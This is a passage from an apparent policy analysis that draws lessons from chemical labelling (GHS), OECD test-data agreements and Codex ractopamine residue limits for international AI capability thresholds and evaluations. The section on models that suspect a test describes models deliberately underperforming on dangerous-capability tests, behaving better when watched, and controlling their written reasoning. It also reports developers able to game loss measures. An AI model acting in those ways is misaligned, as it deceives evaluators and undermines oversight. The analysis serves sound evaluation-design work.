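Suppose a producer dilutes the first substance with water to a concentration of 10 percent. Water doesn't count as toxic, so the right-hand side is 10 ÷ 257, and the mixture's estimate is 2,570 mg/kg, which puts it in Category 5. The undiluted substance carries a skull and crossbones in both Argentina and the EU, but the diluted one carries an acute toxicity warning only in Argentina. At 15 percent, the estimate would be about 1,713 mg/kg, and both Argentina and the EU would require a warning.

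### The building-block approach

The designers of the GHS treated each hazard class, and each category within a class, as a building block, and governments choose the blocks they need. Countries can therefore differ over Category 5 and still comply with the GHS. UNITAR's *Options for Legislation and Standard Setting to Implement the GHS* (2021) counts 29 hazard classes in the ninth edition of the GHS.

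A government that adopts a category should leave the category's cut-off values unchanged and also adopt every more dangerous category in the same class. For oral toxicity, a country can adopt Categories 1 to 4 without Category 5, but it should not adopt only 1, 2 and 4, or move the boundary between Categories 3 and 4 from 300 to 250.

Different blocks suit different audiences. Transport rules leave out long-term health effects because a truck driver needs to know that a load could explode or poison someone in a spill, but is unlikely to get cancer from one delivery. Workplace rules usually include long-term effects because factory workers may handle the same chemical for twenty years.

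This approach made the system much easier to join, since a government could leave out a class it had no interest in without rejecting the rest. The top-down rule also protected the most important warnings, because a country that covers oral toxicity at all has to cover the deadliest poisons.

### How differences returned

Some countries left out whole classes. The United States and Canada did not adopt the environmental hazard classes in their workplace rules. The US omitted them because OSHA's job is to protect workers, not the environment. As a result, Dukeshire notes, a substance can count as a marine pollutant under US transport rules but have no environmental hazard in its workplace classification. Brazil's labor ministry also left environmental hazards out of its rule, but UNITAR found that companies there include them anyway because they follow a national technical standard that does.

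In 2023 the EU, by contrast, added hazard classes that the GHS did not have. They cover endocrine disruptors, which interfere with hormones, and chemicals that persist in the environment and either build up in living things or spread easily through water. A US manufacturer may now have to list a hazard on its European label that does not appear on its American one. The GHS allows this, because countries may require extra information about hazards it does not yet cover, but European and American labels are diverging again as a result.

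Countries also use different editions of the GHS. The UN revises it every two years, and national laws take much longer to catch up. OSHA's *Hazard Communication Standard* (2021) proposed moving the US workplace rule to the seventh edition. The agency issued the final rule in May 2024, after the UN had published the tenth. In Latin America, UNITAR's 2022 comparison found the first edition in force for storing and handling dangerous goods in Ecuador, the fourth in Brazilian workplaces, the fifth in Mexico and the seventh in Chile. Uruguay avoids the problem with a law that updates automatically.

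Using an old edition matters less if a country's trading partners use it too. Australia switched fully to the seventh edition in 2023, and Canada adopted it the same year along with parts of the eighth, according to the United Nations' *Work of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2025). With the US change, three large trading partners now have rules based mainly on the same edition. The UN published the eleventh edition in September 2025, but a shared older edition gives companies more consistent labels than three different recent ones.

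Delays are shortest in the transport sector. Binding treaties cover the international transport of dangerous goods, and the organizations that run them updated all the main ones for January 2025. Some countries, though, have been slow to update their rules for domestic transport.

For some mixtures, the GHS allows more than one cut-off. If an ingredient is known or presumed to harm reproduction, US workplace rules classify the whole mixture at a concentration of 0.1 percent, while the EU does so at 0.3 percent. A cleaning fluid with 0.2 percent of the ingredient is therefore classified as a reproductive hazard in the United States but not in the EU. The UN text includes both figures as a compromise between existing practices, so this difference remains even when countries follow the rule against changing cut-offs.

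Even with the same criteria, experts can classify the same substance differently. ChemADVISOR (2017) compared official classifications of dicyclopentadiene, an industrial chemical used to make resins. Australia, China and the EU put it in Category 2 for flammable liquids, while Canada, Japan and most others in the comparison put it in the less dangerous Category 3. Japan explained that the chemical's flash point, the lowest temperature at which its vapor can ignite, was between 23 and 60°C. The three that chose Category 2 had published no reasoning, so an outsider could not tell whether they had used different data or made a mistake.

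Countries disagree about whose judgment to rely on when classifying chemicals. The United States and Canada encourage companies to follow the cancer classifications of the World Health Organization's cancer agency and the US National Toxicology Program. According to Dukeshire, companies therefore classify carbon black, a pigment that also strengthens tires, as a carcinogen in those two countries but not in most others.

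### Adoption, costs and benefits

At a summit in 2002, governments set a goal of having the GHS fully operational by 2008, but they missed it by a wide margin. UNITAR's *Understanding the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2024) repeats a UN finding that the system was "not operational in more than 120 countries," mostly developing countries and economies in transition. That leaves roughly 70 of the UN's 193 members where it was operational.

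More countries have acted since that 2019 finding. South Africa made the GHS mandatory in workplaces from September 2022, and Kenya and Ukraine introduced rules based on it in 2024. The current goal is for all governments to apply the system by 2030 in all relevant sectors, "as appropriate for their national circumstances." That qualification would let a government claim success after adopting fairly few building blocks.

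The countries that have adopted the system include most of the largest chemical producers, so it covers a much larger share of world trade than of countries. The rest mostly lack staff and money. UNITAR heard that labor departments in Latin America often have too few inspectors and too little equipment to enforce a chemical labeling rule nationwide. A voluntary, flexible agreement removes the political obstacles to joining, but governments still need staff who can read a toxicity study.

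Most of the evidence on costs and benefits comes from organizations with a stake in the system. In *Hazard Communication*, the 2012 rule that brought the GHS into US workplaces, OSHA concluded that the change would "significantly reduce costs and burdens." It estimated costs of about $201 million a year, productivity gains of about $475 million, and 43 fewer deaths a year. These were forecasts by the agency that wanted the rule, published before most companies had changed their labels.

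UNITAR's 2022 report draws on a synthesis of cost-benefit papers by the International Council of Chemical Associations, the chemical industry's global body. Large exporters gain from uniform rules, so the council has a reason to emphasize the savings, but its members also know firsthand what relabeling costs. UNITAR itself exists partly to help countries adopt the GHS, and Germany and Switzerland are the core funders of that work.

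The savings for exporters are plausible, since they need fewer labels. The safety benefits are harder to establish, because researchers would have to compare injuries before and after adoption and separate the effect of clearer labels from other safety improvements in the same years. Companies also found the transition difficult. Argentina gave them 180 days, then extended the deadline by a year for substances and two years for mixtures after many requests from the private sector. Ecuador postponed its rule by four years.

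### Success, or only a common language?

The GHS is arguably a success because governments with very different regulatory cultures could accept it. The EU, the United States, Russia and Japan all use it in some form, and none had to ban a chemical or accept another government's exposure limits. For a poison with an LD50 of 257 mg/kg, the agreement replaced conflicting labels with a single warning in every country that adopted the category, which helps people who handle imported chemicals.

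Critics can answer that the GHS gave countries a common language but left their rules different. Dukeshire concludes that companies usually still need a separate safety data sheet for each country. Her employer sells compliance software, so she has some interest in stressing the differences, but the examples above support her. An exporter still has to check which classes a country uses, which edition is in force and which mixture cut-offs apply.

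On balance, the GHS did what it was designed to do, but that goal was narrower than its name suggests and did not include making countries equally strict. It produced the strongest agreement on severe short-term hazards, where the numbers are clear and the most severe categories come first. It achieved less on hazards whose classification depends on expert judgment, such as cancer, and on environmental hazards, because some regulators have no authority to protect the environment.

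A stricter agreement might have produced more uniform rules, but in fewer countries. If negotiators in the 1990s had tried to agree on which chemicals to ban, they would probably have spent the decade arguing about particular products. They could agree on the 300 mg/kg cutoff partly because it had so few automatic consequences.

### Classes first for AI

A class-first agreement on AI would define shared bands of capability and let each government decide what happens to a model in each band. The simulated network attack with 32 steps shows how this could work. Country A restricts a model that completes 20 steps, and country B acts only at 28. Instead of arguing over which number is right, they could use both as boundaries:

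| Band | Steps completed | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Fewer than 20 | No restriction | No restriction |
| High | 20 to 27 | Vetted users only | No restriction |
| Severe | 28 or more | Vetted users only | Vetted users only |

The model that completed 24 steps would be in the high band in both countries, even though only country A would restrict it. The two governments would also find that they already agree about the severe band, and could make that agreement a common minimum standard without either changing its policy.

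The bands would need at least one shared consequence to have any practical effect across countries. In the GHS, a hazard class determines what goes on the label and the data sheet. For AI, the consequence could be a duty to notify the other governments and give them a standard report on the model's abilities, the tests used and the safeguards in place. Country B could still leave a model unrestricted, but it would know that the model was in the high band.

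The building-block rules would transfer fairly well to AI. A government might adopt bands for biological weapons and cyberattacks but not for manipulation, for fear of interfering with political speech. Within each area it adopted, it would have to use the agreed boundaries and include the most dangerous band. Negotiators should also avoid offering alternative boundaries to close a deal, since the chemical system's two cut-offs for reproductive hazards still produce different labels two decades later.

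Unlike a chemical's toxicity, an AI model's measured ability can rise after release if users give it better tools or let it run for longer. A developer might therefore have to move a model to a higher band months later, so each classification would need a date and a description of the test conditions.

Labels also work because the people who read them usually want to avoid the harm, so someone who sees a skull and crossbones puts on gloves. The people an AI model endangers may never use it, and a public notice placing it in the severe band for cyberattacks could attract the criminals the notice is meant to guard against. Most of the protection would have to come from governments and developers, who would need the detailed report more than the public does.

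The GHS could develop slowly because a chemical's toxicity doesn't change over time. Its negotiators took a decade, and the first US workplace rule based on it came another decade later. AI negotiators don't have twenty years, but they could save time by starting with one or two dangers that governments already take seriously, as the chemical negotiators did when they built on the transport rules. They would also need a way to settle disputed classifications, because producers who classify their own products can reach different results from the same criteria.

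## Making test results comparable across borders

A shared limit works only if laboratories in different countries get similar results when they test the same thing. The GHS boundary of 300 mg/kg between two toxicity categories would mean little if one laboratory counted deaths after a day and another after two weeks. Chemical regulators had largely solved this problem before they agreed on hazard classes, but AI evaluators have not. Two governments could therefore adopt the same threshold, test the same model honestly and reach opposite conclusions.

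### How chemical regulators came to accept foreign data

In 1981, the OECD's members adopted a binding agreement called the Mutual Acceptance of Data. It requires a government to accept another participant's safety data on a chemical if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice.

The test guidelines describe how to run each test. Under those for acute oral toxicity, for example, laboratories withhold food from the animals before dosing and observe them for at least 14 days. Good laboratory practice covers how a laboratory organizes a study and keeps records. Each study needs a named director, written procedures, archived raw data, and quality assurance staff who do not work on the study. The United States introduced such rules in the late 1970s, after officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large American testing company,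 had fabricated results.

Each government inspects the laboratories in its own country and audits some of their studies. Experts from other participating countries periodically evaluate each government's inspection program. A Japanese regulator therefore doesn't need to visit a laboratory in Brazil, because Brazilian inspectors have done so and other governments have checked how those inspectors work.

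The agreement covers data but not decisions, so two countries can accept the same rat study of a pesticide and one can ban the product while the other approves it. Leaving decisions to each country probably made the agreement easier to join, as with the GHS. All 38 OECD members take part, as do Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. In 2019 the OECD estimated that the system saved governments and companies about €309 million a year, mostly by avoiding repeated tests. The OECD runs the system, so it has an interest in a high figure, and the estimate depends on how many tests companies would otherwise have repeated.

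### What an AI test has to specify

An AI version of this agreement would also have to start with test guidelines. Suppose countries A and B agree to restrict any model that "can attack a corporate network on its own." Their testers would still have to settle at least six things:

- Which tasks the model attempts. Chemical test guidelines can be public because rats can't prepare for them, but a developer can train a model on published tasks, deliberately or by accident.
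- How much computation the model may use on each attempt.
- Which tools it gets, such as a web browser or the ability to run code.
- How hard the testers try to draw out its ability. A team that spends a month improving its instructions to the model will usually get better results than a team that spends an afternoon. Testers also need to agree on whether to use a version of the model that refuses harmful requests.
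- How many times the model attempts the task.
- What to do when the model appears to suspect that it is in a test.

These choices can make scores from the same benchmark impossible to compare. Anterola and colleagues give the example of CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws. The best published result on the full set was about 20 percent. OpenAI reported 81.8 percent for GPT-5.5, but on a subset of the tasks and with its own test software. The model was also newer, so an outsider can't tell how much of the difference came from better hacking and how much from an easier test.

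Governments make test results even harder to compare when they keep their methods secret. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but was not releasing it. Governments have good reason to keep the test tasks secret, since a published task soon loses its value. But they could still publish their budget, number of trials and scoring rules.

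### A floor for hacking ability

The cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues proposed in July 2026 is one of the few precise enough for two laboratories to apply in the same way. It uses the simulated corporate network with 32 steps, on which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested successive models. A model would need stronger safeguards once its rate of full completions was distinguishable from zero. Testers would give the model 100 million tokens per attempt, use the same test software and set the number of attempts in advance. (Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model reads and writes.)

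| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The last two models had the same average but very different numbers of full completions. If country B restricted models that complete an average of 28 steps, it would leave both models alone, even though each finished all 32 steps at least twice. Countries therefore have to specify whether a threshold applies to a model's average attempt or its best one.

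Anterola and colleagues chose zero as the dividing line because no model released before 2026 had completed the whole exercise. They also argue that zero is easier to defend than a figure such as 5 percent, since negotiators would have to explain why they had not picked 4 or 6. They propose higher levels for more advanced abilities, and say that current policy questions mostly concern those. When they wrote, no independent laboratory had replicated the results on this network, so there was no evidence yet that different testers would get the same numbers.

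### Does the rule differ from a single success?

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often a model succeeds. GPT-5.5 completed the exercise in two of ten, which gives an exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 56 percent. A model with a true success rate at the bottom of this range would have only a 2.5 percent chance of two or more successes in ten attempts, and a model at the top would have the same chance of two or fewer. The interval for Mythos Preview's six successes is about 26 to 88 percent, which overlaps considerably with GPT-5.5's.

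The UK institute had earlier reported three completions in ten for Mythos Preview. The figure of six comes from a later evaluation, and chance alone could explain the difference.

Anterola and colleagues state their rule in terms of this interval. The threshold is crossed when the lower end is above zero, which they say prevents the outcome from depending on "a single noisy draw." But the rule doesn't do this. If a model succeeds once in *n* attempts, the lower end *p* is the solution to:

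1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.025

For ten attempts, *p* is about 0.0025, and it remains above zero however many attempts the testers make. With no successes, the lower end is exactly zero. The rule is therefore equivalent to a simpler one, that any observed completion crosses the threshold.

The simpler rule is still reasonable, because a model that can't complete the exercise won't complete it even once unless the testers make a mistake or the answers leak. But a model with a low success rate may complete the exercise in one country's test and not in another's. If the true rate is 5 percent, a laboratory that makes ten attempts has a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one completion. Two countries that each make ten attempts would reach different conclusions about 48 percent of the time. With 100 attempts each, they would disagree only about 1 percent of the time.

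Failures in a small test are also weak evidence of safety. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 31 percent. Anterola and colleagues list the success rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex as below 5 percent, but supporting that figure with the same kind of interval would take 72 failures in a row.

Governments could reduce these disagreements by pooling their attempts, so that a completion in any participating laboratory counts for all. They could also require the lower end of the interval to exceed 5 percent, which takes at least three completions in ten. Mythos Preview would cross that threshold, but GPT-5.5 would not. This rule would guard against a single odd result, but negotiators would have to defend the 5 percent figure, something Anterola and colleagues wanted to avoid.

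### Why the budget belongs to the threshold

Models do better on this exercise when they can use more tokens. Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59 percent when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount, with no sign of a plateau. A model that fails every attempt at 100 million tokens might succeed at a billion.

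The claim that a model "cannot complete the exercise" therefore means little without a stated token budget. If country A tests with 100 million tokens and country B with 10 million, B has a looser limit even if the two laws have the same wording. A developer could also choose a small budget to keep its model below the threshold.

A fixed budget that was realistic in 2026 may soon be too low, because criminals can afford longer attacks as computation gets cheaper. Tokens also differ between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in the LessWrong forum post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. A budget of 100 million tokens would therefore allow a Claude model to read and write less text than a GPT model. Testers could set the budget in dollars or computing operations instead, but prices change, and companies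 rarely disclose how much computation their models use per token.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. It might underperform on tests of an ability that would lead to restrictions, or act more cautiously.

Test results are harder to compare when models may recognize that they are being tested. Anthropic recently gave four models an automated test for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that conflicts with what a model's developers intend. Scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the most capable. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet. Its lower score may therefore reflect better behavior or a greater ability to notice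 tests.

A model that completes the network exercise has the ability, whatever it believed about its situation, but a model that fails may have suspected a test and not tried. Suppose a model fails ten attempts and mentions in six of them that it is probably in a test. If testers set those six aside, the remaining four failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 60 percent. Even that limit may be too low, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

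A shared protocol should require testers to report how often a model expressed suspicion that it was being tested, and to treat a run of failures as inconclusive if it did so often. Testers could then make the exercise more realistic, or train the model on such tasks to bring out hidden ability. But testers detect suspicion mainly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and this method is becoming less reliable. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less readable, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier Claude models at controlling its written reasoning when asked.

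### The proposal to use perplexity

Tests of specific dangers can also miss abilities that nobody thought to test for. Partly for this reason, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 22, 2026), an essay that proposed common limits for AI developers, recommended a more general measure, perplexity.

For each token in a passage, testers record the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. They then calculate:

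log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

Log-perplexity is the pretraining loss discussed earlier. Better predictions give a lower score. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69.

The limits would also draw on other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but could not predict which ones. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

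The scores OpenAI and Anthropic published are not comparable. OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Its GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761, while Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 0.237 in Anthropic's measurements. The two models have similar capabilities, scoring 176.4 and 179.4 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. If regulators applied a limit of 0.70 to the published figures, all of OpenAI's released models would be within it, but Anthropic's first Claude model, which scored 0.313, would have crossed it in March 2023.

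Such gaps arise partly because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,170. One divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and scores 0.90 per token, while the other uses 1,800 tokens and scores 0.65. Testers can fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters. Davidmanheim notes that OpenAI employees quickly said such an adjustment would be easy. But thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that differences in datasets and training methods also affect the score.

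A neutral body could solve the dataset problem by giving every developer the same new text. Ivanov did something similar with 19 downloadable models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He used only text that appeared after the developers collected their training data, and adjusted for differences in tokens. Scores on web text, code and other material were strongly correlated, which suggests the choice of text need not be a serious obstacle. Applying this method to closed models would require their developers' cooperation.

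### Anthropic's objections

In his reply for Anthropic on December 4, Kaplan listed three drawbacks of loss as the basis for a limit. The first is its blind spot for reinforcement learning, which 机器之心 illustrates with pairs of scores from the two companies' models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
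| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The first four models are from OpenAI. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Anthropic's three Sonnet models had almost the same loss, but the last scored 10.5 points higher than the first. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had raised a similar concern about laws that assume progress comes from larger pretraining runs.

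Ivanov's data give a rough estimate of how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among the models he studied, capability at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52 percent (uncertainty range 35 to 75 percent) as fast as the best downloadable models were improving overall. If the same pattern held for closed models, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure the pattern would hold, especially since a cap would push developers to put more effort into other kinds of training.

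Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure. Companies want to score well on most benchmarks, but under a limit they would want their loss to look worse than it is. They could, for example, raise the measured loss by changing the last phase of pretraining, without harming the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost almost nothing. To score worse on a broad capability index, a company would have to sell a weaker product or lie about its results. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate gaming would be easy, but thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most alternatives.

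The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone could make AI less safe, because developers would rely more on reinforcement learning. Flawed rewards in that stage can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what people want. Kaplan cites the misalignment scores of the four Claude models as early evidence that stronger pretraining helps, but Fable 5.2's test awareness makes this evidence hard to interpret.

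There is also disagreement about what OpenAI's loss figures show. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organization METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. The capability index did not speed up nearly as much. Thezvi doubts that the sudden change is a measurement artifact, though he reports that concern and notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of test text.

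Kaplan's objections are convincing against a limit based only on loss, but weaker against Pachocki's actual proposal, which included other measurements. Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models, including a broad capability index. But scores on its own index are hard to compare too, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. A three-point gap between the companies could therefore come from the setup. Negotiators who adopted such an index would have to specify budgets, tools and effort in the same way as for the network exercise.

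### Joint tests by governments

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes formed in 2024, has begun to work on these details. It now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

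In the network's November 2024 pilot, American, British and Singaporean testers examined a model from Meta. A second exercise in early 2025 covered safety in ten languages, and a third that year tested AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. The exercises were mainly about testing methods, not ranking models. They showed that small choices, such as the wording of instructions, the model's settings and the scoring method, can change a result. In the language tests, the institutes also found that people still needed to check how AI models graded the answers.

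These exercises used mostly public benchmarks, and none was used to decide whether a model had crossed a legal threshold. They are therefore only indirect evidence of how often two governments would agree that a model had crossed one. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance document on best practice, a step toward common test guidelines. The network still has no equivalent of the OECD rule that binds members to accept each other's data.

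Countries also have no common system for inspecting the laboratories that test AI models. Developers run many of the most important tests themselves, on models that outsiders can't see. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place independent evaluators from several organizations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices and report incidents. This resembles laboratory inspection under the chemical agreement, except that the inspectors are invited by the company rather than sent by a government.

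The network could check whether its members get consistent results before any treaty depends on them. When chemists develop a new test guideline, several laboratories usually test the same substances independently and compare their results. AI institutes could do the same with one model and a written protocol, without seeing each other's results until all of them had finished. China is not a member, so the exercise would be more useful if a Chinese laboratory took part. Testers could begin with a downloadable model so that no developer would have to share secrets.

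## Setting a common number: how food residue limits are derived

Hazard classes and shared tests let governments describe a danger in the same terms, but each still picks its own limit. For food, governments also agree on the limits. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, run jointly by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), adopts maximum residue limits, which are the highest concentrations of a pesticide or veterinary drug allowed in a food. Countries don't have to adopt them, but trade law gives them extra weight.

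Some steps in deriving a limit rest on measurements and others on choices. Ractopamine is a good example because the calculation is public and fairly short. Farmers feed this drug to pigs and cattle in the last weeks before slaughter so that the animals put on more lean meat. It acts on the same receptors as adrenaline, so the main concern for people who eat the meat is its effect on the heart.

### Experts recommend, governments adopt

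Two committees of independent experts do the scientific work. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) covers veterinary drugs, and the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR) covers pesticides. Much of their evidence consists of unpublished studies from the manufacturers.

The experts first look for the highest dose with no observed effect. They divide that dose by a safety factor to get the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. Separately, they estimate how much residue remains in food when farmers use the product as directed, and propose limits that properly produced food should meet. Finally, they check whether someone eating food at those limits would stay within the acceptable daily intake.

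The draft limit then goes through an eight-step procedure, which Codex Alimentarius' *About Codex texts* introduces:

1. The commission approves the work.
2. The secretariat arranges a first draft, which for residues comes from the experts' recommendation.
3. Governments and interested organizations comment.
4. A specialist committee of government delegates considers the comments and revises the draft.
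5. The commission adopts the text as a draft standard.
6. Governments and organizations comment again.
7. The specialist committee considers the new comments.
8. The commission adopts the final standard.

The commission can skip steps 6 and 7 for uncontroversial drafts. The Turkish Ministry of Agriculture and Forestry notes that governments may also comment on how a standard would affect their economic interests. Politics can therefore influence a Codex standard, but governments have set occasions to object, after the experts have published their reasoning.

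### From six volunteers to a daily intake

JECFA reviewed ractopamine in 1992 but set no acceptable intake, because it could not identify a dose without an effect. It reviewed the drug again in 2004 with new data, including a study in which six healthy volunteers took single doses that rose from 67 to 597 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, with 48 hours between doses. Ungemach's *Ractopamine (addendum)*, which sets out JECFA's toxicology review, reports that larger doses made the heart beat faster and pump more blood. JECFA took the lowest dose, 67 micrograms per kilogram, as the no-effect dose.

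It then applied a safety factor of 50. A factor of 10 allowed for differences between people, and a further factor of 5 protected sensitive individuals and allowed for the small number of volunteers.

67 ÷ 50 = 1.34 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day, rounded to 1

For a person who weighs 60 kg, the ceiling is therefore 60 micrograms a day.

The volunteers' heart readings are measurements, but JECFA had to choose which study to rely on. The no-effect dose was 2 micrograms per kilogram in dogs and 125 in monkeys. JECFA judged that monkeys predict the human response better than dogs, and preferred the human data to both. If it had used the dog study and the customary factor of 100 for animal studies, the acceptable intake would have been 0.02 micrograms per kilogram, one fiftieth of the figure it adopted.

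In *Safety evaluation of ractopamine* (2009), the EU's food safety authority (EFSA) rejected the human study as a basis for any limit. Its experts pointed out that the study was designed only to find suitable doses for a larger trial, that the volunteers knew they were taking the drug, and that six people were too few to detect a modest effect. They could not be sure that even the lowest dose had no effect. They also thought the safety factor gave too little protection to people at higher risk from drugs that stimulate the heart.

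JECFA's secretariat replied that EFSA had reviewed no new data and had not done its own risk assessment. JECFA had weighed all the relevant studies, not just this one. The American Institute in Taiwan (2012), the de facto US embassy there, quoted this reply in defense of the drug.

EFSA's statistical objection is strong. If none of six people reacts to a dose, the true share of people who would react could still be as high as 46 percent, by the same method that gave 31 percent for a model that fails all ten attempts. JECFA set a number despite the weak data, and added a factor of 5 to widen the margin, partly for this reason. EFSA considered that approach too but preferred to set no number, arguing that a larger factor could not make up for so many uncertainties because its size would be "more or less arbitrary."

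Boison, Sanders and colleagues report that for zilpaterol, a related drug, JECFA had no dose without an effect to start from, so it used one that caused a slight increase in tremor.

### From treated pigs to 10, 40 and 90

The residue limits come mainly from what remains in the meat of properly treated animals. MacNeil and Soback, in *Ractopamine Hydrochloride*, describe the calculation. They pooled studies in which pigs ate feed with the highest recommended concentration of the drug, and in which researchers slaughtered the animals 12 hours after their last feed. The kidneys contained 27.6 micrograms per kilogram on average, with a standard deviation of 22.1. To cover nearly all properly treated pigs, JECFA added three standard deviations. It then multiplied by 0.89 to convert from the salt that farmers use to the drug itself:

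(27.6 + 3 × 22.1) × 0.89 ≈ 84

JECFA recommended a limit of 90 for kidney. The same calculation gives about 32 for liver, but JECFA recommended 40. For muscle it gives 8.5. JECFA chose 10, which is twice the smallest amount an ordinary control laboratory could be expected to measure reliably, so the muscle limit depends partly on laboratory equipment.

JECFA then checked the limits against a standard diet that is deliberately heavy on meat. Laboratories test for ractopamine itself, but liver and kidney also contain its breakdown products. To include these, JECFA multiplied the ractopamine residues by 5 for liver and 6 for kidney, and it treated the breakdown products as being as harmful as ractopamine.

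| Food | Limit (micrograms per kg) | Eaten per day | Multiplier | Daily intake (micrograms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle | 10 | 300 g | 1 | 3.0 |
| Liver | 40 | 100 g | 5 | 20.0 |
| Kidney | 90 | 50 g | 6 | 27.0 |
| Fat | 10 | 50 g | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 500 g | | 50.5 |

The total is 84 percent of the 60-microgram ceiling, and almost all of it comes from liver and kidney. Codex adopted the limits in July 2012 by a margin of two votes, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012).

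A kidney with residue above the limit is not necessarily dangerous. If the kidney in the standard diet contained 95 micrograms per kilogram instead of 90, total intake would rise to 52 micrograms, still below the ceiling. The excess would mainly suggest that the farmer had not used the drug as directed.

### How the choices change the answer

The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time. The first, fifth and sixth rows use JECFA's estimates, as does the intake in the last row. The other figures are simple recalculations.

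| Assumption | Ceiling (micrograms per day) | Intake (micrograms per day) | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| JECFA's 2004 calculation | 60 | 50.5 | 84% |
| Acceptable intake not rounded down | 80 | 50.5 | 63% |
| Safety factor of 100 instead of 50 | 42 | 50.5 | 120% |
| Person who weighs 50 kg | 50 | 50.5 | 101% |
| Typical residues instead of the limits | 60 | 9.0 | 15% |
| Typical residues in Chinese pigs from Wuhan | 60 | 30.8 | 51% |
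| Wuhan pigs, with 200 g of kidney as the only organ meat | 60 | 61 | 102% |

If JECFA had used a safety factor of 100, it would have had to change something else to recommend the same limits. The fourth row shows that the choice of whom to protect also matters, although a smaller person would usually eat less.

The Chinese government challenged the assumed diet because many people in China eat lung, stomach and intestines, which the standard diet leaves out. It also wanted to know whether local breeds and farming methods would lead to different residues. Its laboratories in Wuhan, Beijing and Guangzhou fed the drug to three types of pig. Codex asked JECFA to review the results, which FAO (2010) published.

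Residues in liver were similar to those in the original studies, but residues in kidney were much higher. After JECFA converted the results to its own way of measuring, the median kidney residue in the Wuhan study was 90.4 micrograms per kilogram. About half of those pigs would have exceeded the limit of 90 even though they had received the drug as directed. JECFA warned that the conversion could be quite inaccurate.

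The reviewers also simulated a person's intake on every day of an 80-year life. On the standard diet, intake from the Wuhan pigs exceeded the ceiling on fewer than 2 percent of days. When 200 grams of kidney replaced the usual liver and kidney, the share rose to about 51 percent. Few people would eat that much kidney every day, since it was close to what the heaviest consumers in a Chinese survey ate.

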